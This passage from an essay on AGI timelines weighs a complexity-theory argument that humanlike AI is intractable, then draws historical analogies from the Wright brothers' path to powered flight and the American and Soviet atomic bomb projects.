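Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a person. Ingenia can collect examples, each of which pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Strings of 0s and 1s represent both, and *n* is the length of the longest situation. The finished program, *A*, must fit within a size limit *K*, which stands for the available computer memory. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*, Ingenia needs a program for which

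Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The program must choose a humanly possible behaviour more often than a random choice would, by some margin *ε*(*n*). If people might show two of ten possible behaviours, a random choice is right 20 per cent of the time, and the program has to do a little better. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of *n*.

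Ingenia's conditions are otherwise favorable. The examples contain no errors, every learning method that anyone will ever invent is freely available, and a suitable program certainly exists. The method doesn't have to work every time. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable under these conditions, it must be even harder for real engineers, who train on messy text from the internet.

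The technical meaning of "intractable" depends on the difference between solving a problem and checking a solution. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Sudoku, an example from Quanta Magazine (2023), is easy to check but can take a lot of trial and error to solve. A problem is NP-hard if a fast way to solve it would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it. If the number of steps doubles each time a problem grows by one unit, a problem of size 100 takes about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

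The proof relies on a puzzle that van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies strings of *n* bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver only has to say which. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour. She could use it on the puzzle as follows:

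1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the human behaviour, and feed these examples to the learning method.
2. Run the method many times, and test every program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Keep the best program. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, repeated runs will almost certainly find a program that beats chance. If no program can beat chance, nothing Ingenia finds will pass the test. A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method can exist.

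Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind. They also argue that engineers cannot build the mind one ability at a time, because a fast way to make the parts and join them would also be a fast way to make the whole. Olivia Guest, one of the group, told ScienceBlog that we would run out of natural resources long before machine learning produced an AI that could draw on its knowledge in conversation as people do.

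### Does the theorem apply to people?

Guerzhoy finds the mistake in the first of Ingenia's three steps. That step applies a method for learning human behaviour to strings and labels that have nothing to do with humans, and nobody has shown that the method would work on them. The proof needs a method that can learn from any data a computer could quickly generate. Computer scientists have known for decades that no such method exists, if the usual assumptions hold, but Ingenia only needs one that learns human behaviour.

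He shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. Every other part of the proof stays the same. It would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks were already doing so in 2012. It would also show that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones. The networks succeeded on ImageNet because their design suited natural images, which are highly structured. Human behaviour has structure too. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules.

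Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and colleagues consider it important that their data is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to generate it in reasonable time. He replies that this condition still allows plenty of data that no person would produce, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it.

Guerzhoy thinks it would be difficult to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out such scrambling themselves with pen and paper. Including the written steps in the examples may make the learning problem much easier, while leaving them out may make it an unnatural problem that nobody needs to solve. A full repair would also require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

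AI has often worked in practice on problems that are hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem that Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published in 1992. They proved that even for a network with only three units, it is NP-complete to decide whether any settings of its connections would classify a given set of examples correctly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, yet engineers train networks with billions of connections.

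Finding proofs is hard in the same sense. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses a theory of the real numbers in which a computer can in principle settle every statement, but finding the proofs takes exponentially long in general. AI models have nevertheless proved famous conjectures in much richer areas of mathematics. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a June post on the blog Computational Complexity, observed that AI was bringing most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes stayed unbroken. This makes sense if the problems people care about usually have structure that a learner can use, since code designers try to leave none.

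Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated the objection that AI plainly works. They answer that engineers can only produce a system by a procedure that finishes in a reasonable time, so the system cannot have solved an intractable problem. They argue that it must therefore go wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds it humanlike has not tested it critically enough. But this answer depends on the theorem covering human behaviour, which Guerzhoy disputes.

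The low bar that van Rooij's group set for Ingenia is another problem for their argument. A language model continuing an English sentence is far more likely to produce a word that a person might have used than a random choice from its vocabulary would be. They could reply that the theorem is about how fast the required computation grows, so a system may do well in short situations while matching people in longer ones takes vastly more computation. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, but it would mean that we can't use the theorem to work out at what length the trouble starts, and people only ever deal with situations of limited length.

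Guerzhoy has also used evolution against claims of intractability. If no physical process could feasibly produce creatures with human language, then their appearance on Earth was either an exponentially unlikely accident or a sign that P equals NP. He would sooner doubt the standard belief that P does not equal NP. This argument works better against sweeping claims than against van Rooij's theorem, because the theorem concerns learning from examples of human behaviour, and evolution had no such examples.

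The paper that presents the theorem is still right that nobody can call AGI inevitable on mathematical grounds. Guaranteeing that a search will succeed in practice requires a method that reliably finds the answer in a realistic time, and no one has proved that they have one for AGI. Guerzhoy agrees, and claims only that the question is open.

### A target that nobody can define

AGI has no test that everyone accepts, whereas the Wright brothers could tell whether they had flown, and the physicists at the first atomic test could tell whether the bomb had exploded. In December 2008, the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules in *Nature* for judging when technology is likely to solve a problem. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* explains that they contrasted vaccinating children with teaching them to read. Extensive research on both has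 improved vaccination much more than reading lessons.

Sarewitz and Nelson wrote the rules for policymakers, and ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* presents them as a guide to where governments should invest. Sarewitz and Nelson had social problems in mind, such as disease. Applying the rules to AGI means treating the lack of AGI as the problem and AI research as the proposed fix. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz describe the original rules as a broad heuristic and recommend them as one screening step in a longer process of choosing technologies. The rules can help people judge whether research is likely to succeed, but not how many years it will take.

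The first rule is that the technology itself should contain most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine produces immunity in almost any clinic, whereas a reading method's results depend on the teacher, the child and the school. AI research only partly meets this rule. More computation and data make a neural network better at predicting its training examples for anyone who trains it competently. But nobody has found an equally dependable link between better prediction and the ability to do every cognitive job.

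The second rule is that people must be able to judge the results by clear and uncontroversial criteria. Researchers can't count general intelligence the way health officials count measles cases. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why a machine can't be general in an absolute sense. Suppose a learner knows the answer to every yes-or-no question except one. If every pattern of answers is equally likely, the last answer is still as likely to be yes as no. Every method of learning therefore does equally badly when averaged over all possible worlds. A learner can do well only across a particular range of tasks, which somebody has to choose.

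Defining AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans do is one such choice. It avoids the mathematical objection, though people will still argue about which tasks to include. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, would rather base the discussion on computational complexity, which has exact definitions. The dispute over Ingenia suggests that this would not settle much, because complexity theory measures the hardness of precisely stated problems and nobody has stated AGI as one.

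It is possible to hit a vague target. Natural selection produced intelligence without a definition of it. Developers first train language models to predict the next piece of text, which is a clear goal, and the models gain many other abilities in the process. Developers then train the models further on tasks with clear measures of success. Under the second rule, we would expect the fastest progress where such measures exist, and by late 2026 AI was indeed strongest in mathematics and software. We should also expect slower progress in jobs like managing people, where even experts disagree about who did well. The rule also implies that after the first plausible candidate for AGI appears, people will probably argue for some time about whether it qualifies.

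The third rule is that research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccine researchers had one, because each new vaccine used a basic method that already worked. When Sarewitz and Nelson published their rules, AGI researchers had no such core. They were working on logic, statistics, simulated brains and robots, and success with one approach rarely helped the others. The rule would have counted heavily against AGI then, but it counts much less now that nearly all the leading developers train large transformers in broadly similar ways and can build on one another's improvements. Brooks and Byrnes would answer that the field has settled on the wrong core. If they are right, developers will keep improving it without reaching AGI.

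## Powered flight: insight, experiment and engine power

Early aviators also disagreed about where to start. *The Early History of the Airplane*, by Orville and Wilbur Wright, describes one school that put engines on wings and left control for later, and another that learned to glide first. The brothers, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, sided with the second school. On 17 December 1903 they made the first powered, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine.

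People explain the Wright brothers' success in different ways. Somebody may have had a key insight, or the Wrights may have experimented more patiently than anyone else. Engines may also have become light enough that somebody was bound to fly at about that time. This last explanation is the most encouraging for people who expect AGI to follow from computing power, because they think computers play the role that engines played in flight.

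### Cayley's principle

The English engineer George Cayley had the basic idea about a century before powered flight. According to History of Information's *George Cayley Founds Aerodynamics & Invents the Airplane*, he separated thrust from lift in 1799. Inventors had spent centuries trying to copy flapping wings, which provide both. Cayley proposed a fixed wing for lift and a separate source of thrust.

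In *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), Cayley calculated how hard an engine would have to pull to keep a flying machine in the air. Air pushes on a tilted wing at right angles to its surface, and he split this force into a large part that holds the machine up and a small part that slows it down. For a man and machine weighing 200 pounds, with 200 square feet of wing tilted at 6 degrees and moving at 35 feet per second, the part that slows the machine comes to 21 pounds, so the engine would have to pull steadily with that force.

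Cayley concluded that the only thing missing was an engine with more power for its weight than animal muscle. A pull of 21 pounds at 35 feet per second takes about 1.3 horsepower, so each horsepower would hold up about 150 pounds, before allowing for the air resistance of the pilot and frame. But the light steam engine he proposed would have weighed 153 to 163 pounds per horsepower with its fuel and water, so it could not have lifted its own weight. He had also heard of an experimental engine that burned oil of tar and weighed only about 50 pounds per horsepower, but its fuel cost too much.

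In 1809, George Cayley did not expect to wait long for powered flight. He thought skilled craftsmen could do the remaining work, and he believed he had already solved balance and steering because one of his gliders had sailed steadily down a hill. The first powered flight came 94 years later, in 1903.

### The glider that lifted too little

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s and published a table of how much lift curved wings give at different angles. He balanced by shifting his body, and he died after a fall in 1896. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright (1901) estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air over five years. He thought lack of practice was the main reason nobody had solved the problem of flight. He and his brother Orville planned to practise for hours at a time by flying a glider like a kite in a steady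 wind.

They first had to work out how large to make the wings. NASA gives the equation that engineers used in 1900:

*L* = *k* × *V*² × *A* × *c*

Here *L* is the lift in pounds, *V* is the speed of the air in miles per hour and *A* is the wing area in square feet. The pressure coefficient, *k*, is the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat plate of one square foot that faces it squarely. The lift coefficient, *c*, is the lift of a particular wing at a particular angle, as a fraction of the force on a flat plate of the same area. The values of *k* and *c* can't be worked out from the equation and have to be measured.

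The Wrights used 0.005 for *k*, a value that went back to the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. Lilienthal's table gave 0.545 for *c* at an angle of 3 degrees. Their 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing, so in a wind of 17 miles per hour they could expect

0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds.

The calculated lift was just enough to support the glider and its pilot, which together weighed 240 pounds. At Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the wind at the angle used in the calculation would not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds. Wilbur Wright estimated that the real lift was barely a third of the calculated amount.

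The brothers later settled on about 0.0033 for *k*. NASA calculates almost the same value from the density of air and the drag of a flat plate. Smeaton's value therefore overstated lift by about 50 per cent, but correcting it explains only half of the shortfall. Wilbur also suspected that his wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, and that Lilienthal's lift coefficient was nearly 50 per cent too large. Applying these corrections one after another gives:

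| Correction | Predicted lift |
|---|---|
| None | 243 pounds |
| Pressure coefficient of 0.0033 | 160 pounds |
| Wind speed of 14.8 miles per hour | 121 pounds |
| Lift coefficient of 0.363 | 81 pounds |

The final figure is a third of the first, which matches what Wilbur saw. The match is partly luck, because his corrections were rough and he thought placing one wing above the other had also reduced the lift somewhat.

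Better values of *k* were already available. Cayley's measurements from 1809 give about 0.0039. According to Truth in Aviation History (2014), a blog that sides with the American scientist Samuel Langley, Langley had arrived at 0.0033 before the Wrights did. But published values ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, and designers had no good way to tell which was right.

### The wind tunnel

According to an account from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Orville recalled that Wilbur was so discouraged that he said people would not fly within a thousand years. But within weeks the brothers were testing Lilienthal's table. They mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on a horizontal bicycle wheel so that the wind's force on one opposed its force on the other. According to the table, the two should have balanced with the wing at 5 degrees, but Wilbur Wright (1901) reported in *Wilbur Wright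 to Octave Chanute* that it took 18 degrees.

The Wright brothers then built a wind tunnel and tested nearly 50 small wings at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5 degrees, for a total of more than 900 readings. By December 1901, according to Tom Benson of NASA, they had the most detailed data in the world for designing wings.

The Wright brothers almost doubted their instruments when they measured more force on a flat square plate at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, because everyone before them had measured the opposite. If they were right, a weathervane made of two plates set 80 degrees apart could not point steadily into the wind. Any small turn would put more force on the plate at the smaller angle to the wind, which would push the vane further round. They built such a vane, and it turned away from the wind as predicted.

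Lilienthal's table turned out to be correct for his own short, rounded wings, but the Wrights had applied it to longer, rectangular ones. They needed many experiments to find this out, but they were not trying things at random. They knew from an equation which quantities to measure, and they credited the books they later distrusted with helping them avoid hopeless designs.

### Learning to steer

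In September 1901 Wilbur Wright told a meeting of engineers in Chicago that people already knew how to build good enough wings and engines. He said the age of flying machines would arrive when somebody solved balance and steering. He was too optimistic about the wings, but there was good evidence that engines were powerful enough and that balance and steering were unsolved. In the 1890s the inventor Hiram Maxim had built an 8,000-pound steam machine that could lift itself, but nobody could balance or steer it, and Maxim gave up after spending $100,000.

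A pilot has to control three movements: the nose tipping up or down, the wings rolling to one side, and the machine turning left or right. Most designers wanted an aeroplane that would right itself, so they set the wings in a shallow V or hung the weight low. The Wrights judged that such machines would keep rocking and behave badly in wind, so they decided to build one with no tendency to right itself and leave the balancing to the pilot.

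A small movable surface in front of the wings raised or lowered the nose. To control roll, the pilot twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. *An Evaluation of the Wright 1901 Glider* (Kochersberger, Ash and colleagues, 2002) traces this idea to a cardboard-style box with its ends cut out, which Wilbur twisted by pressing on opposite corners.

Twisting the wings unexpectedly swung the glider the wrong way, because the steeper side met more air resistance and slowed down. Kochersberger and colleagues found the same fault when they tested a full-size copy of the 1901 glider in a modern wind tunnel. Adding a fixed fin at the back made the glider dangerous, and the brothers eventually replaced it with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides, some against winds of 36 miles per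 hour.

Twisting the wings is the best candidate for a single key insight in powered flight, but the Wright brothers took three seasons of gliding to make it work. Their powered machines of 1904 and 1905 still sometimes tipped over in a turn whatever the pilot did, and they did not fully fix this until the end of September 1905.

### A propeller, an engine and a rival

The Wrights had hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from shipbuilders, but they learned that marine engineers still relied on rules of thumb after a century of using propellers on ships. So they treated a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral, and after months of argument they could design one from their own tables. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's. With propellers like Maxim's or Langley's, the Wrights would have needed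 16 horsepower to get the thrust they got from 12.

The Wright brothers' engine was unimpressive. They asked manufacturers for an engine that produced 8 horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds, got no suitable offer, and built one themselves with their mechanic, Charles Taylor. It ran on a test block six weeks after they began designing it. It gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds and then dropped to 12, which they later realised was less than half of what an engine that size should produce. If it met its planned weight, it weighed at most 17 pounds per horsepower. The engineer Octave Chanute, who introduced Wilbur's 1901 lecture, had already reported gas engines at 12.5 to 15 pounds per horsepower and steam engines at 10.

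This engine was still good enough to lift about 750 pounds, including the pilot. The first flight lasted 12 seconds, and the fourth and longest that day lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet.

Langley had more money and a much better engine than the Wrights. He ran the Smithsonian Institution, and in 1896 he flew a steam-powered model about three-quarters of a mile. The US War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a person. His assistant, Charles Manly, developed an engine that produced about 52 horsepower and weighed roughly 200 pounds with its cooling water, or 4 pounds per horsepower. In October and December 1903, Langley's team launched the machine by catapult from a houseboat on the Potomac, with Manly on board. It fell into the river both times, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

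Langley blamed the launching gear, and he may have been right about the immediate cause. But Manly had no experience as a pilot, and the machine relied on V-shaped wings to keep it level from side to side. A very light engine was clearly not enough by itself. The Wrights' engine produced about a quarter as much power per pound, but they could steer their machine and knew how to fly it.

### What nobody understood in 1903

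The Wrights could calculate lift from their measurements, and they built their aeroplane without the mathematical theory that explains it. Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Zhukovsky in Russia worked out that theory between 1902 and 1906. In their theory, the lift on each foot of wing equals the density of the air, times its speed, times the circulation, which measures how strongly the air flows around the wing. People also still disagreed about how birds soar. Wilbur wrote in 1901 that nobody definitely knew what held a soaring bird up, although he was almost certain that it was a rising current of air.

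Whether the breakthrough came quickly once people knew the principle depends on what counts as knowing it. It came 94 years after Cayley's account, which gave the right general layout but didn't let people tell a good wing from a poor one. It came two years after the wind tunnel tables of 1901, which did let them make that distinction.

The Wrights produced their tables only because the two gliders they had already built disappointed them. A large part of the work of inventing the aeroplane went into making the principle precise enough to use. The shorter figure counts only the time after that work was complete, so it gives less support than it seems to for the view that AGI will follow quickly from the right idea.

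### Did engines set the date?

Kokotajlo thinks the Wright brothers' insights and experiments explain who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened. He guessed that the key variable was the engine's power-to-weight ratio. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for engines from before and after 1903. The ratio improved over time and matched that of bird muscle at about the time of the first flight.

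Chanute's figures support him. In about 1886 the lightest steam engines weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. At that rate, a 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds, nearly as much as the Wrights' whole aeroplane and its pilot. Probably no one could have flown with such an engine, however well they understood wings. Others were close behind the Wrights. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in Paris in November 1906, though his success wasn't fully independent, because European aviators had heard reports of the Wrights' gliders by then.

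Kokotajlo's data has gaps. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Many of the points for steam engines use the weight of an entire locomotive, and Kokotajlo guesses that the engine might be half of that. The figure for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo doubts that any of this changes the picture much, and he is probably right if the errors are no larger than a factor of two. Engines became six times lighter in the 15 years that Chanute described, so an error of that size would move the date of the crossing by about six years rather than several decades.

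Hindsight is a more serious problem. Anyone who knows that people first flew in 1903 can look for a quantity that passed some natural-looking threshold around then. Kokotajlo guessed before he saw the data, but he already knew the date. In Kokotajlo's favour, Cayley had chosen the same variable in 1809 and compared it with muscle. But Cayley could not have used it to forecast a date. In a later part of the same paper, printed in March 1810, he admitted that he didn't know how much power birds use in flight.

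Bird muscle is also a somewhat arbitrary benchmark. How much power a flying machine needs depends on its wings, its propellers and its air resistance, and the Wrights improved all of these. Maxim's machine had enough power to lift itself about nine years before they flew. For most of those nine years, the main obstacles were probably poor control and poor data. Nine years is short compared with the 94 between Cayley's paper and the Wrights' flight, so Kokotajlo's conclusion still roughly holds, but a delay that long would matter a great deal to anyone planning for AGI.

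Kokotajlo's stronger claim, that enough extra power makes insight less necessary, has less support. He illustrated it with an imagined U-shaped craft with its weight at the bottom and a rotor on each tip. In a later review of his own essay, he conceded that he had fallen for the "pendulum rocket fallacy", the belief that hanging the weight below the thrust keeps a craft upright. Some early aviators also trusted low-hung weight too much. Kokotajlo still thinks the general point is right, but the mistake made him take more seriously the possibility that AI researchers lack important insights. Langley's crashes are also weak evidence against the claim, because Kokotajlo had in mind engines a hundred times better, while Langley's was about four times better than the Wrights'.

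### Is computing power like engine power?

Flight shows that inventors can copy an ability found in nature before they fully understand it, and without copying it well. *flights of wonder*, which summarises a comparison of aircraft with animals by the research group AI Impacts, reports that the animals mostly did better. It estimates that a monarch butterfly can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. But one case cannot show how often inventions go this way. Kokotajlo would like somebody to study other inventions with an obvious counterpart in nature. If flight proved typical, he would count that as strong evidence that AGI is near.

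Computing power has some advantages over engine power. An AI developer can buy more chips, but Cayley could not have solved his problem by buying more engines, because each one would have added weight as well as power. Computing power also does some of the design work, since training uses it to find the settings of a neural network's connections. Engine power could not help the Wrights find the shape of the wing, which they had to work out themselves using a wind tunnel.

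The comparison is much weaker for estimating how much power is enough. The Wrights calculated that they needed about 8 horsepower before they had an engine. Nobody can make the same calculation for AGI. Shulman and Bostrom's figures for one neuron range from 1,000 to ten billion operations per second. A human brain has nearly 100 billion neurons, and thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain's first thirty years would take somewhere between 10²³ and 10³⁰ operations.

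Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. On the low estimate, AI had passed its equivalent of bird muscle by 2022. Kokotajlo's debater Shorty allowed a few years after that for working out the details, and those years are nearly over. On the high estimate, GPT-4 fell short by a factor of 50,000. An aviator in 1890 who was as unsure about engines would have learned very little from Kokotajlo's graph.

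Flight also had a sharp threshold that AI may not have. Wright compared aeroplanes with boats. A boat that reaches 40 miles per hour with 1,000 horsepower can still do 4 miles per hour with one. An aeroplane that needs 1,000 horsepower to fly at 50 miles per hour might need 500 to fly at 25, and it could not stay up at any lower speed. He thought people solved travel by land and water in the nineteenth century, but could not solve flight until the twentieth, because inventors working on land and water travel could start with small successes and build on them.

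So far AI has been more like the boat. Small language models were useful for some tasks, and larger ones became useful for more. If this continues, the Wrights' first flight is a poor guide to how suddenly AGI will arrive, even if engines are a fair analogy for what makes it possible. Byrnes would disagree because he thinks language models and AGI depend on different algorithms, so we can learn little from steady progress in language models about how abruptly AGI will start to work.

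## Nuclear fission and nuclear fusion: known physics, different difficulty

A nuclear chain reaction has an even sharper threshold than flight. The reaction dies out just below the threshold and grows just above it until something stops it. Physicists crossed that threshold within four years of discovering fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. By 1939 they understood how fusion makes stars shine, but a fusion power plant has proved much harder to build. Fission and fusion both belong to nuclear physics, so their histories are a good test of how much knowing the physical laws helps.

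### From Szilard's idea to the bomb

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the hope of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Physicists at the time split nuclei by firing protons at them. Protons and nuclei repel each other because both are positively charged, so only about one fast proton in a million hit its target, as Gosling explains in *The Manhattan Project* (2010). The accelerators used far more energy than the reactions released.

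The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way round this in London the same year. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, have no charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could set off another reaction, and the process would sustain itself. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he did not know which element would work, and none of the ones he tried did.

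The right element was uranium. Enrico Fermi bombarded it with neutrons in Rome in 1934 and split it without realising. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann repeated the experiment in Berlin at the end of 1938 and identified one of the products as barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Physicists soon found that each splitting nucleus also releases spare neutrons, as Szilard's idea required.

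Even then nobody knew whether a bomb was possible. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and only one part in 140 is uranium-235, which can. A reaction in natural uranium takes tons of the metal, plus graphite or something similar to slow the neutrons, and a reaction that relies on slow neutrons would blow the uranium apart before much of it had split. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in England, considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 and estimated that about a kilogram would explode. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, which is still light enough for an aeroplane to carry.

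The American government had moved slowly until then. Its first grant for uranium research, in February 1940, was $6,000, and Fermi had thought a bomb unlikely. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a British group that built on Frisch and Peierls's work, predicted a bomb in about two years, and Gosling credits its report with turning the American effort around. Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a pile of graphite and uranium. The United States exploded a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

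The bomb therefore came twelve years after Szilard's idea and five years after Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Five years is easier to defend if knowing a principle means being able to tell workable designs from hopeless ones, because before 1940 nobody could say whether a bomb needed a kilogram of uranium or many tons. The timing was also lucky. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts the bomb among history's sudden jumps and notes that by the time people understood it was possible, it was already worth developing on a huge scale. American industry was ready to build the bomb as soon as the physicists were ready, whereas Cayley's aeroplane had to wait for better engines.

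### What happens when k passes 1

A chain reaction's multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one split nucleus that go on to split another. The rest escape, or other atoms absorb them without splitting.

Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. If *k* is 0.99, the number shrinks by 1 per cent in each generation, and after a thousand generations the expected number is 0.04, so the reaction is almost certainly over. If *k* is 1.01, there are 21 million neutrons after a thousand generations.

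In uranium-235, *k* depends on the size of the ball. Neutrons escape through the surface, which grows with the square of the ball's width, while the amount of uranium they might hit grows with the cube. A larger ball therefore loses a smaller share of its neutrons, and *k* stays above 1 if the ball is large enough. If *k* were 2, about 80 generations would be enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram. A generation in a bomb lasts roughly ten billionths of a second, so the chain reaction would take less than a millionth of a second, and half the energy would come from the last generation.

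Fermi's pile crossed the threshold much more gently. It reached a *k* of about 1.0006 and produced half a watt. At a thousandth of a second per generation, the number of neutrons would have doubled in just over a second if they had all come out immediately, but it took about two minutes. Slightly less than 1 per cent of the neutrons from fission come out late, some by most of a minute, and the chain reaction in the pile could not grow without them. This delay is lucky, because it makes fission reactors controllable by giving operators time to insert rods that absorb neutrons.

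Fermi expected the crossing. His colleagues had built 16 smaller piles that autumn and measured how neutrons multiplied in them. Below the threshold, each neutron starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. As the pile grew, Fermi could track this rise and predict which layer of graphite and uranium would take *k* past 1. The builders therefore had plenty of warning, though the rest of the world had none. Builders can sometimes tell that a machine is approaching a threshold even if it does nothing useful until it crosses it.

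### Most of the effort went into the metal

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives the cost of the American bomb project up to the end of 1945:

| Part of the project | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly for separating uranium-235 | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, for making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
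| Los Alamos, for designing the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Overheads and heavy water | $64 million | 3% |

The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion, or about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. More than 80 per cent went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made uranium-235 and plutonium, an artificial element that also splits easily. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists were necessary to build the bomb but could not have built it alone.

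The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the project during the war, because turnover was so high.

Uranium-235 was hard to separate from uranium-238 because the two are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about 1 per cent. One laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect a gram of uranium-235. Nobody knew which method would work on an industrial scale. The MAUD Committee recommended pumping uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily, and dismissed both plutonium and magnetic separation. The Americans funded all three. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb went through the magnetic plant, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. The committee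 had correctly judged that a bomb was possible, and its mistake about plutonium and magnetic separation did little harm because the United States could afford to pursue all three approaches.

Wellerstein judges that German scientists made some errors but weren't far behind in their understanding, and that Germany was nowhere near a bomb because its work never became an industrial programme.

A problem that takes up a small share of a project's budget can account for much of its difficulty. In 1944 Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors gives off too many stray neutrons for the planned design, which fired one piece of metal into another. The pieces would have begun to react too early and blown apart. The laboratory had to learn to crush a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives from all sides. If it had failed, the $390 million spent on Hanford would have produced nothing usable in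 the war.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence had thought a test was possible by mid-1950 but unlikely before mid-1953. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* says the Soviet bomb was much easier to forecast than AGI, partly because the Americans had only one country to worry about.

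The Soviets knew that a bomb would work, and they had stolen the design of one. A commenter on Wellerstein's post about the workforce argues that knowing it would work mattered more than having the design, since the scientists at Los Alamos could not be sure of success until they tested their own bomb.

The wartime record partly supports this. The New York Review of Books recounts that by 1942 a young Soviet physicist had noticed that American journals no longer printed papers on nuclear physics, concluded that the United States had a secret project, and written to Stalin. Soviet spies also obtained the MAUD report. Soviet leaders therefore knew early that foreign experts took the bomb seriously, yet their programme stayed small until Hiroshima. Afterwards, according to TheArticle's *Stalin's bomb*, Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, that he could have anything he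 wanted. Proof that the bomb worked seems to have led Stalin to provide the money, although the war with Germany had also just ended.

The stolen design also saved time. Kurchatov preferred a bomb of his own team's design, but he and Stalin decided that copying the Nagasaki bomb would be quicker. David Holloway, a historian of the programme, believes that espionage saved months or even years (Carnegie Corporation, 1995). Kurchatov wrote that it let his team skip many laborious stages.

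Neither advantage could supply the Soviets with plutonium. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet bomb took about 600,000 people, more than the Americans employed on theirs during the war. The Soviets also needed four years from Hiroshima to their first test, whereas the Americans needed two years and seven months from the Chicago pile to theirs. The comparison is a little unfair, because the German invasion had wrecked much of Soviet industry, but it shows how much work can remain for a country that already knows how to build a bomb. AI may be easier to copy, since a thief who took a trained model's files would have the finished product, and rival laboratories often catch up within months without stealing anything.

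### Why fusion needs heat, density and time

Fusion is harder to start than fission because the nuclei that must join are positively charged and repel each other. They fuse only if they collide fast enough to overcome that repulsion, and even then most bounce off. Physicists had produced fusion in an accelerator by the early 1930s, but only about one nucleus in 100 million fused, according to IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024). A power source needs fuel so hot that its nuclei keep colliding at high speed without an accelerator. At such temperatures, atoms separate into a plasma, a cloud of nuclei and electrons.

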